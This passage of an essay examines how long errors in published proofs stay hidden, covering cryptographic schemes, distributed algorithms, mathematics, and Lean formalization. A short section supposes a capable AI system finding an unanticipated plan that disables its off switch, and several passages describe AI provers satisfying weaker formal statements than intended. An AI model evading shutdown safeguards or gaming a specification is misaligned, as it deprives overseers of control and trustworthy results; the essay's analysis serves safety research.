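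In 2001, Shoup pointed out in *OAEP Reconsidered* that no such proof existed. A reduction has to simulate the decryption service without the secret key. Bellare and Rogaway did this by searching the attacker's calls to the scheme's hash functions, because producing a valid ciphertext requires calling those functions on the right inputs first. But the sender also calls them when encrypting the target, so an attacker might alter the target in a way that reuses the sender's random value without learning it. A real receiver would decrypt the altered ciphertext, while the simulated receiver would reject it. The 1994 argument therefore covers only attackers who make all their decryption requests before they see the target.

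Shoup also proved that no reduction of the standard kind, which treats the attacker and the one-way function as black boxes, can close the gap. He then found that RSA-OAEP with exponent 3 is secure after all, "essentially by accident", because of special algebraic properties of RSA. His proof, like the original one, treats the hash functions as perfectly random. Other researchers soon extended the result to every exponent, but their reduction is inefficient and so gives a weaker guarantee at practical key sizes.

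RSA-OAEP users had therefore been relying on a security claim that was true, although its proof was flawed. Those who had used OAEP with a different one-way function had no proof, and no prospect of getting one by the usual methods.

### Three failed proofs for XCB

XCB encrypts a disk one sector at a time. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer proposed it in 2004 and published a revised version with a security proof in 2007. The IEEE, an engineering body, made that version a standard in 2010. Chakraborty, Hernandez-Jimenez and Sarkar (2013) found an easy attack for sectors whose length is not a multiple of the cipher's 16-byte block, which they described in *Another Look at XCB*. They also gave a new security proof for sectors whose length is a multiple, as on ordinary disks.

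Bhati, Verbauwhede and Andreeva broke that case too in their 2024 paper *Breaking, Repairing and Enhancing XCBv2 into the Tweakable Enciphering Mode GEM*. XCB encrypts everything except a sector's last block by combining it with a keystream, a long string of random-looking bits that depends on a starting value Z. Anyone with the key can compute Z from either the plaintext or the ciphertext, and both computations use the same hash function h with the same key. The hash is linear, so changing its input by S changes its output by h(S), whatever the input was.

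An attacker who wants to read a sector needs two requests:

1. Change the ciphertext by S, leaving the last block alone, and ask for its decryption. The starting value for this request is Z ⊕ h(S).
2. Change the resulting plaintext by S in the same way, and ask for its encryption. The starting value changes by h(S) again, which brings it back to Z.

The second request uses the same keystream as the original sector. An attacker who combines the request's plaintext with its ciphertext gets the keystream, and can then recover all but the last 16 bytes of the original sector, which is typically 4,096 bytes long. The attacker needs a way to get chosen data encrypted and decrypted, but the proofs were supposed to cover attackers with that ability.

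Both proofs assumed, without saying so, that two hash values combined with ⊕ are as unpredictable as one. This is false when the hashes share a key, because changing both inputs by S leaves the combination unchanged. Bernstein stresses that both papers had passed refereeing. McGrew and Fluhrer confirmed the attack, and Bhati and Andreeva presented it at a leading cryptography conference in *Breaking the IEEE Encryption Standard XCB-AES in Two Queries* (2025).

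Bhati and colleagues first proposed to repair XCB by giving the two hashes separate keys, and they published a security proof for the repaired scheme. Peng Wang and colleagues broke that scheme too. In an appendix, Bhati and colleagues trace the flaw in their own proof to the same step where they had already found a similar mistake in the two earlier proofs.

### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

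Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that the claims made for "provable security" are overstated. According to Bernstein, they took the OAEP case as a warning and asked who reads the long, badly written proofs of obscure schemes if a short, well-written proof of a famous one could go essentially unexamined for seven years.

Their survey collects many more failures. In one, Hugo Krawczyk designed a faster variant of a method for agreeing on secret keys. The designers of the original method had included a check on incoming keys to stop a known attack, but Krawczyk left it out because his proof did not seem to need it. Koblitz and Menezes report that his proof had flaws and that the same attack worked on some versions of the new method.

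Some of the survey's cases should not count towards an error rate for proofs. For example, Yehuda Lindell's 2009 proof about Bluetooth pairing covered a simplified version of the protocol, and in 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann attacked a detail that this version left out.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), a reply to an earlier article by Koblitz and Menezes, Goldreich argues that cryptography needs rigorous proof more than any other field because attackers deliberately push systems into "untypical states", where a designer's intuition is useless. In a 2007 comment that Bernstein quotes, he called the known cases of flaws in published security proofs "unfortunate (and rare)".

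Neither side gives an error rate. Koblitz and Menezes list failures without counting the proofs that held up, and Goldreich gave no figures or citations for "rare". Bernstein adds that people may hear of a security proof but not of an error later found in it, which would make flaws seem rarer than they are. Few flaws could also be known even if many exist, as with errata in mathematics. Bernstein's random sample of papers on attack algorithms may eventually help to settle this.

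Enough security proofs have failed to rule out the idea that they hardly ever fail in important schemes. Inoue and Minematsu name several other examples from authenticated encryption alone, among them an NSA design and multiple entries to a recent competition. They also list GCM, a very widely used scheme that remained secure while researchers repaired its proof. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell's textbook describes proofs of security as an "iron-clad guarantee", but Bernstein points out that its third edition needed a correction to a theorem that lacked a necessary condition.

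### Algorithms for unreliable computers

Distributed algorithms let several computers work together even if some fail. In the worst kind of failure, a Byzantine fault, a computer can send different false information to each of the others. Designers usually prove that their algorithm tolerates a certain number of such faults.

In 1985 Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith published an algorithm for keeping computers' clocks in step, as a flight-control system requires. Each computer periodically reads all the clocks, substitutes its own time for any reading that differs from it by more than a set limit, and adjusts its clock to the average. With four computers and a limit of 10 milliseconds, a faulty clock can appear 9 milliseconds fast to one computer and 9 milliseconds slow to another, which pushes their averages 4.5 milliseconds apart. The paper's theorem states conditions under which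 the good clocks stay close together despite such faults.

John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke checked the proof by machine a few years later. They considered the original paper unusually precise but found flaws affecting its main theorem and four of its five lemmas. As far as they knew, none of the paper's readers had noticed. The algorithm survived, but some of the repairs slightly changed its assumptions and the permitted values of its parameters. An engineer who had followed the published conditions exactly could have built a system that the corrected theorem does not cover.

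Zyzzyva, a protocol that Ramakrishna Kotla and colleagues published in 2007, makes a group of servers agree on the order of clients' requests. It gains speed by letting the servers carry out requests before they have finished agreeing. Its designers claimed that correct servers could not end up with conflicting histories, but in 2017 Ittai Abraham and colleagues, two of whom had helped design Zyzzyva, showed that they can. A request can finish by a fast route or a slower one. When the servers change leaders, the new leader has to work out from partial reports which requests have finished, and the rule for weighing evidence from the two routes can pick the wrong request. The counterexample needs only four servers and one or two changes of leader, and the conflict appears in the first request.

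### Two gaps in quantum theory

Two recent cases from theoretical computer science and quantum information turned out better. In January 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen announced a proof that MIP* = RE. The theorem concerns a verifier who questions two provers with unlimited computing power. The provers cannot communicate, but they share quantum entanglement, which lets them correlate their responses. The verifier can use these responses to check a "yes" answer to any problem whose "yes" answers a computer could eventually confirm, such as whether a given program ever stops.

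The proof relied on a low-degree test that Vidick had analysed in 2013. In this test, the verifier asks one prover to describe a polynomial along a random line or plane and asks the other for its value at a random point on that line or plane. If their answers nearly always match, both provers should be answering from a single polynomial of low degree. Later in 2020, a mistake was found in Vidick's proof that this still holds when the provers are entangled.

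The five authors switched to a test that limits the degree in each variable separately. (The polynomial x²y² has total degree 4 but degree 2 in each variable.) They proved that entangled provers cannot cheat this test, which was enough to recover MIP* = RE and several earlier results, but not Vidick's theorem about the original test.

The generalized quantum Stein's lemma concerns a laboratory that must decide whether many copies of a quantum state are a particular entangled state or something unentangled. It gives how fast the chance of one kind of mistake shrinks as the number of copies grows. Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a proof in 2010. In 2022 they joined Mario Berta and others in a paper describing a gap in it. According to a passage that Bernstein quotes, the gap "puts into question a number of established results in the literature". One of these was a kind of second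 law of thermodynamics for entanglement. The lemma stayed open until 2024, when Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki, and separately Ludovico Lami, published new proofs.

| Result | Proof published | Flaw reported | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP is secure with any one-way function | 1994 | 2001 | No standard proof is possible, but the RSA version is secure |
| OCB2 prevents forgery | 2004 | 2018 | False |
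| XCB is secure for any sector length | 2007 | 2013 | False |
| XCB is secure for whole blocks | 2007, 2013 | 2024 | False |
| Clock synchronization | 1985 | About 1990 | True under slightly different conditions |
| Zyzzyva keeps servers consistent | 2007 | 2017 | False |
| MIP* = RE | 2020 | 2020 | True, with a different test |
| Generalized quantum Stein's lemma | 2010 | 2022 | Open for two years, then proved |

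The table lists famous failures, so its share of false claims is not an estimate of the share among other flawed proofs. The difference between the two groups still makes sense. Each claim about OCB2, XCB and Zyzzyva rules out a certain failure under every sequence of events, however contrived, so one sequence that causes the failure makes the claim false. MIP* = RE needed only some test that worked, so a different test could replace one that failed.

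### What an adversary changes

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the flaw in OCB2. Inoue and Minematsu's attack succeeds on the first attempt, but it needs a message containing one particular 128-bit block, which a random block matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A machine that tried a billion random two-block messages a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of using a suitable first block, and it would still have to construct the forgery.

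In pure mathematics, an exception that rare would seldom matter, just as the exceptions to Roos's theorem did not matter to people working with familiar categories. But an attacker deliberately looks for unfamiliar cases. Goldreich's argument for rigour therefore also shows why errors in security proofs are so serious. If intuition and testing cannot protect the untypical states, only the proof can, and an error in the proof leaves those states unprotected.

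One benefit of attackers is that some publish their attacks. Cryptographers make careers out of breaking each other's schemes, so they have a stronger reason to read proofs critically than most mathematicians do. They still took 14 years to find the flaw in OCB2, but once it was public, users could move to OCB3.

### Which pattern an alignment guarantee would follow

A guarantee about a powerful AI system could fail the way security proofs do, even if the system has no wish to defeat its designers. Suppose the designers rely on a theorem that plans which disable the off switch never score best, but its proof omits one unusual kind of plan. A system that searches well for the highest-scoring plan will choose the omitted kind whenever it scores best, however rare it is. The system might also find exceptions that no human reviewer could. The designers would have no equivalent of OCB3 to switch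 to afterwards.

The gentler pattern could apply to AI because designers have some say in what their system looks for, whereas cryptographers cannot choose their attackers. Yudkowsky has long argued that nobody should build a system that searches for ways around its safeguards and then trust the safeguards to hold. If designers succeed in building a system that does not search in this way, it would meet exceptions to a theorem only by chance, and a theorem that fails once in 2¹²⁸ cases could be treated as true in practice. Zyzzyva's false guarantee may similarly have caused little trouble for a decade because most computers that fail do not do so in the most damaging way possible.

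This argument works only if something other than the theorem keeps the system from searching for exceptions. If the theorem is supposed to ensure that the system has safe goals, it is circular to excuse errors in the theorem by assuming safe goals. An exception to a theorem about how fast a training method converges is likely to stay rare in practice if the system cannot influence the training. But for a theorem about which actions a capable system will choose, the record of security proofs is the safer guide.

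## Measuring how long errors stay hidden

If a design gets only one attempt, its safety depends on how many errors in its theory people find beforehand. That depends on the detection lag, the time from a result's publication to the discovery that it is flawed or false. The thirteen results below had lags of 7 to 58 years.

| Result | Published | Flaw found | Lag in years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
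| OAEP's security | 1994 | 2001 | 7 | Shoup re-examined the proof |
| Alesker's theorem | 1999 | 2007 | 8 | Author's erratum |
| Nakamura and Uhlmann's theorem | 1994 | 2003 | 9 | Authors' erratum |
| Kempe's four-colour proof | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | Heawood's map |
| OCB2's security | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | Researchers reread the proof to learn from it |
| XCB's security for whole blocks | 2007 | 2024 | 17 | Attack |
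| Stability of two-Higgs-doublet potentials | 2006 | 2026 | 20 | Formalization |
| Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem | 1986 | 2026 | 40 | Formalization |
| Roos's theorem | 1961 | 2002 | 41 | Neeman's counterexample |
| Baker's theorem on invariant domains | 1970 | 2016 | 46 | Duval noticed a missing case |
| Roby's lemma | 1976 | 2024 | 48 | Formalization |
| Gödel's claim about identity | 1933 | 1984 | 51 | Goldfarb's counterexample |
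| Dulac's theorem | 1923 | 1981 | 58 | Ilyashenko lectured on the problem |

The median lag is 20 years, and only three of the thirteen flaws became known within ten. Some of the dates are debatable, but the alternatives don't change the median. The two errata give the year the authors told their readers, and the authors may have known earlier. Logicians doubted Gödel's claim for nearly 20 years before Goldfarb disproved it. Duval saw Baker's mistake in 2016, but a full account appeared only in 2018, and using that date would make the lag 48 years.

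One more case could change the median lag a lot, because no result in the table has a lag between 20 and 40 years. In 2026 Axiom's software flagged a gap in a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann had stated an assumption and never proved it. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Scott Kominers of Harvard had taught the theorem dozens of times, and the colleagues he consulted about the gap assumed that Aumann knew the answer. Adding this 50-year lag to the table raises the median from 20 to 30 years.

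### Why the table is not a sample

People retell these stories partly because the errors lasted so long. Bernstein's running list of proof errors has nine more cases with both dates, and their lags run from one year to fifteen. Adding those nine to the original thirteen lowers the median to 12.5 years. (He doesn't always cite the first person to notice an error, so some of these lags may be shorter still.)

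The table omits errors that nobody has found, which distorts any comparison between periods. The seven results from before 1990 have a median lag of 46 years, and the six later ones have a median of 11.5. In 2026 a theorem from 1994 cannot have a lag of more than 32 years, so the table can include only the errors from that time that somebody found fairly quickly. The lower median therefore doesn't establish that mathematicians now check four times as fast.

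Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. It can also estimate how long errors stay hidden when readers haven't found them all. Suppose an audit of 100 twenty-year-old papers finds ten flawed ones, and readers had already caught four of them, after 3, 7, 12 and 18 years. Those four took an average of 10 years to catch, but that average leaves out the six that readers missed for all 20 years. Together the ten flaws went unnoticed for 3 + 7 + 12 + 18 + (6 × 20) = 160 years, and readers made four discoveries in that time. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the best estimate is 4/160, or 2.5% a year, and the average time to discovery is 40 years. At that rate, readers would find only 12% of a theory's flaws in its first five years.

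Without the audit, nobody would know about the other six, and a statistician would have to assume a value for p, the yearly chance that readers discover a given flaw. After t years, readers would have found a share 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ of the flaws. Suppose 1,000 theorems appeared 20 years ago and readers have found flaws in 50 of them.

| Assumed chance of discovery per year | Share of flaws found after 20 years | Flawed proofs in total | Still hidden |
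|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 57 | 7 |
| 5% | 64% | 78 | 28 |
| 2% | 33% | 150 | 100 |
| 1% | 18% | 275 | 225 |

The same 50 discoveries are compatible with 7 hidden flaws or 225, depending on a number that nobody has measured.

The yearly chance of finding a flaw may not be constant either. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports that the time mathematicians take to settle a conjecture roughly fits a constant chance per year, but people work on famous conjectures on purpose, and hardly anyone looks for flaws in ordinary lemmas. Suppose that half of the flawed papers have a 10% chance of discovery each year and nobody ever opens the other half again. The 50 known flaws would then imply 64 hidden ones instead of 7, but the discovery dates would look the same. An audit of randomly chosen papers, like the one Bernstein has started, could distinguish these two cases, which data on known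 errors can't do.

### Simpson's counterexample to Kapranov and Voevodsky

A published counterexample doesn't always settle whether a theorem is true. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about describing spaces with algebra. Topologists study a space through the paths in it, the ways of sliding one path onto another, the ways of deforming one such slide into another, and so on. They claimed that a fairly rigid algebraic structure, in which the rules for combining these paths and deformations hold exactly, can record all of this information for any space.

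Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that no such structure can do this for a sphere, the surface of an ordinary ball. The problem involves two-dimensional loops, which are sheets with their edges pinned to a point. Two of these loops can change places by passing round each other clockwise or anticlockwise, and on a sphere the two ways are different. The rigid structure's exact rules make them the same, so it loses information about the sphere.

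Voevodsky did not accept this until the autumn of 2013. He explained in a 2014 essay that he and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and had convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson had not identified the wrong step in their proof, so it was hard to tell which paper contained the mistake. Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians heard of the doubts and avoided the theorem, but nobody pressed them about it.

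The lag from publication was 7 years to the counterexample and 22 years to Voevodsky's agreement that the theorem was wrong. For an engineer who had asked him in 2005 whether the theorem was safe to use, the 22-year lag would have been the relevant one, because Voevodsky had not yet accepted the counterexample.

### How Baker's mistake spread

Baker's theorem is about functions that, like eᶻ, are smooth on the whole complex plane and are not polynomials. A region is completely invariant if it equals its preimage, the set of points that the function sends into it. Baker claimed that such a function cannot have two separate completely invariant regions. He tried to prove the more general claim that, given two separate regions without holes, at least one has a preimage in more than one piece.

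*On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions* (Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith, 2018) sets out the argument and its flaw. Suppose both preimages are in one piece.

1. Baker picks a point z₁ in the first region and a point z₂ in the second, and joins them by a straight segment.
2. He chooses them so that the function sends two separate curves onto this segment. One runs from p₁ to p₂ and the other from q₁ to q₂, where p₁ and q₁ go to z₁, and p₂ and q₂ go to z₂.
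3. Since the first preimage is in one piece, a curve inside it joins p₁ to q₁. A curve inside the second preimage likewise joins p₂ to q₂.
4. After some trimming, the four curves enclose a four-sided patch. Baker says that the function must spread this patch over an unbounded area, which is impossible because the patch is bounded.

The last step holds if the regions are simple blobs. Duval noticed that the second region might instead curl round z₁ and cross the segment again, as the letter C curls round a point inside it. The image of the patch can then stay bounded, and there is no contradiction.

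Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith then showed that the general claim is false. For the function eᶻ + z, they constructed infinitely many separate regions without holes, each with a connected preimage. Baker's theorem could still be true, since completely invariant regions are a special case, but his method cannot prove it. Domínguez (2018) tried to supply the missing case in *A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components*. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith reply that this proof would also contradict their example. *Sum of the exponential and a polynomial* (2024) still describes the question as open.

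The same flaw appears in six papers from 1970 to 2008, two of them by Baker. Mathematicians cite some of the six heavily for other results. But only one further published theorem turned out to be false, and no other paper had used it. Several results that relied on Baker's work can be proved with a different argument, and the rest are open.

Reusing the argument did not expose the error. In later papers, researchers worked through a version of the argument and repeated the mistake, presumably because they pictured the regions as Baker had.

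### What keeps a flaw hidden

Voevodsky thought his own errors went undetected because readers trusted him, and trust in the author probably helped to hide the gap in Aumann's theorem too. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, Voevodsky adds that readers are less likely to check an argument that resembles correct ones.

An error in a proof can also stay hidden because the conclusion is true, so nobody can find a counterexample. Isaac Newton solved a probability problem in two ways, once correctly by listing the cases and once by a completely wrong argument that gave the same answer. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, readers missed the error for more than 250 years. In a milder case, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* project found a faulty step in a lemma that Zeilberger had published in 2018. Zeilberger (2026) agrees that the step is wrong and says it is easy to fix. He thinks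 the referees probably read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma, which is true.

Other flaws stay hidden because nobody needs the result. Three papers, by Bhattacharyya, Hinkkanen and Fang, extended Baker's theorem to functions on the plane with one point removed. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith found no other paper that cites these results, so an error in them could have lasted indefinitely.

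An error can stay hidden after someone finds it, because the finder may not publish it. In a mailing-list discussion with Paulson and colleagues, Manuel Eberl wrote that formalizing almost any non-trivial proof uncovers mistakes or gaps, but that people usually consider them too minor to publish. Even for more serious ones, he put the chance that the authors answer a polite email at about 50:50. Nie and colleagues may have found an example of an unreported error in a definition that two books had misprinted. The team that formalized the odd order theorem in 2012 used a correct version of that definition. If the team noticed the misprint, they knew of it 14 years before FormaTheoria's report.

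### The two-Higgs-doublet condition

Formalization uncovered an error in a physics paper that had shown none of the usual warning signs. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, and a popular extension has two. A version of this extension makes physical sense only if its potential energy cannot fall without limit, a condition called stability. In 2006 Maniatis and colleagues published a test for stability that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, chose their paper because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong.

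The energy depends on the overall size K of the fields and on a direction k, which is a point in a ball of radius 1. It has the form

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ are polynomials in k. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This does ensure that the energy has a lowest value in each direction. But the lowest values in different directions may themselves have no lower limit.

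In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ is k₂ and J₄ is (1 − k₁)². The potential passes the test because J₂ is never negative in a direction where J₄ is zero. In the direction (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), for a small angle θ, the lowest energy is −J₂²/(4J₄), or roughly −1/θ². That is about −100 when θ is 0.1 and −10,000 when θ is 0.01. The energy keeps falling without limit as θ shrinks, so it has no minimum.

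Tooby-Smith expects little damage, because the error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists test only the K² term. He is more worried that this was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalize. As with the first paper in Bernstein's sample, a single early failure makes a tiny error rate unlikely, but we can infer little else from it.

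### Whether AI auditing has shortened the lag

By late 2026 AI systems could check some proofs much faster than people could. Axiom's agents took at most 24 days to find the error that Walter's readers had missed for 40 years. Such checks can also find errors in new papers before they appear. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a paper whose arguments had passed several independent AI reviews. On 31 July its author asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize it, and by the next day the formalization had exposed gaps in two of the cases, which the model then repaired. The AI reviewers had missed these gaps when reading the proof as ordinary prose, so an AI system's approval of a proof is much weaker evidence than a formalization.

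AI auditors also catch errors in theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports an AI audit of 50 theorems that people had already translated into Lean and reviewed. In seven of the papers, a missing assumption made the printed theorem false. Most of the omissions were trivial, but the journal's referees had let them through. In another 11 cases, the mistake was in the Lean translation.

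None of this gives a before-and-after measurement of the lag. Audits of old papers will make recorded lags longer at first, because they uncover a backlog of old errors. The three flaws in the table that formalization exposed had lasted 20, 40 and 48 years. AI does not deserve credit for all three. Tooby-Smith did not use it extensively, and Chambert-Loir came across Roby's error while translating the material for a project led by people. *Formal Papers* will produce mostly shorter lags, since 94% of its papers date from 2020 or later, according to Noles.

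Confirming an error may now take longer than finding it. Zeilberger confirmed the error in his lemma within days of the release, but most of the 1,109 papers with a "refuted" result still need someone to compare the Lean statement with the original. Like Voevodsky in 1998, their authors have a counterexample and must work out whether it applies to their own theorem.

AI also increases the number of papers that need checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Five weeks later the total was still three, so either few serious errors remained or readers had stopped looking. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) expect readers to miss more errors over time, because people have too little attention to keep up with an unlimited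 supply of automated proofs. That is a reasonable fear for papers that only people check. But the team behind a one-attempt design can pay for an audit of every result it uses, including the old lemmas that everybody trusts, instead of waiting for readers to find errors.

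## Finding what a correct proof leaves open

Suppose the designers have that audit done, and a proof assistant accepts every theorem they use. The design can still fail if a formal statement differs from what they need, if the proof assistant has a bug, or if an assumption behind a theorem is false. A reviewer should start with the statements, because even a thorough check of the wrong theorem does not show that the design works. The reviewer can leave the assumptions until last, because checking the proof more carefully will not show whether they are true.

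### Reading the formal statement

Kevin Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zero, so it doesn't mean what a reader would take it to mean. This specification gap is fairly harmless, because anyone who tries to prove the statement will notice the mistake.

A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for instance, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a program never exceeds its budget and writes the condition as "budget − spending ≥ 0" with both amounts as natural numbers. Lean will accept a one-line proof, even for a program that spends ten times its budget.

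Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five widely used benchmarks of Lean statements for testing AI provers. In one problem, an earlier translation expressed "N is the smallest period of this sequence" by assuming that no number below N is a period. Zero is below N, and every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no sequence satisfies the assumption. A prover could therefore derive the answer from the contradiction without doing the intended mathematics.

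The audit ran programs that search for suspicious patterns, such as a subtraction that might go below zero. They produced 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems. Most are only warnings, but 398 come with a mechanical certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample.

The 398 certified faults in 10,000 problems, about 4%, do not give a sound error rate. The 10,000 problems include 13 versions of the five benchmarks, so the same problem can appear several times. More than half of the faults (208) are in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems, and nearly all of those 208 come from declaring axioms that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, or at most 2.5%. The true share of bad translations is probably higher, since the programs can certify only the more mechanical mistakes.

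Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, and two AI provers that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions. In their tests on another benchmark, ProofNet, provers scored lower after people had repaired statements that were too weak. They also describe an AI system that solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the proof turned out to be trivial. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a safety theorem that is much easier to prove than anyone expected.

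AI systems can help compare a formal statement with the original. In a test on 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its flags were right. Newer models may well do better. For a design with a few dozen key statements, the false alarms would be manageable, and the 9% of mismatches it missed would be the bigger worry.

Authors can also make the comparison easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper and marks any assumption the paper leaves implicit. When its developers tried it on their own work, it proved all twelve results in one paper as printed. In another, it proved 20 of 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

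Reading a formal statement takes longer when Lean's main library lacks the definitions it needs. Buzzard writes in the Xena Project that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. He had also met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions behind Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that those definitions are right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

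### What OpenAI's Lean code proved

OpenAI's October 2026 release had a more obvious gap, because the Lean code for about 38 results omits the main theorem. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, so the gap affects about 13% of them. An unreleased internal model wrote the 722 papers in the release, which address 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an independent advisory group on how to publish the papers and set up a procedure for revisions.

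One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise and presented the code only as accompanying the paper. But a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

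The sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three other papers invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed somewhere in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof that it can. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and that the formalization took another 17.

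Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof may not support the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean revises its translation until Lean accepts it, but it doesn't have to keep the original reasoning. To show this, they gave ChatGPT a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

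They found two mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. One is in a lemma about solving an equation. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. The other is in a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where the code proves a different inequality by a different argument.

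Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. The functions in the lemma are smooth, so they can be differentiated any number of times, and needing one more derivative is presumably no obstacle. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code "tells us that the theorem is correct", and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that Lean has not checked it. This makes no difference to someone who needs only the theorem, but someone who takes the lemma from the paper and relies on four extra derivatives is using a version that Lean never checked.

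They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops), which no program can solve. Working out what an ambiguous text means can depend on a mathematical question that no program can answer. Human translators face the same limit, but it applies to translating all possible texts and doesn't stop anyone from checking one particular statement.

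The problem itself had a bigger specification gap. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its official wording of the problem, from 2000, includes an option that allows an external force to act on the fluid. Most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one, according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026). OpenAI's proof uses the option, with a carefully contrived force. Ten days after the release, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force. Luis Silvestre, of the University of Chicago, considers the prize problem settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem is apparently settled and the evaluation is deliberately unhurried.

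To find this gap, someone had to compare the official wording with the reason for asking the question. Comparing the Lean theorem with the wording would not have exposed it, because the wording allows a force. A person or AI system looking for a proof will tend to prove the easiest version that the wording allows, and for a safety theorem that version may omit what the designers cared about most.

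### Checking the checker

Once the statement is right, reviewers should test the software that approved the proof. Someone other than the author should run it, which can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

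A tick on the screen doesn't always mean the kernel, the small program that makes the final check, has approved the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsense proof as correct because of a flaw in how it handled text, not in the kernel. In versions before 4.20.0, a command called "apply?" could report success when the kernel had not checked a finished theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

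Soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of something false, are more serious. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody had ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two in Lean 4 within a week. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026).

The other bug was found through an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the apparent disproof as AI-assisted Lean code. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a contradiction, which meant the same trick could have "disproved" any statement.

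Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users define a new type of object by listing the ways to build it. For example, a tree can be defined as a label with a list of smaller trees attached. That definition uses the type "list of trees" before "tree" is fully defined, so the kernel generates a helper type, in effect a list just for trees.

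Some types also have a phantom parameter, which isn't used to build their objects. When the kernel generated a helper type from one of these, it dropped the phantom parameter and never checked whether the expression supplied for it made sense. A suitably chosen meaningless expression could make the kernel accept a proof of False.

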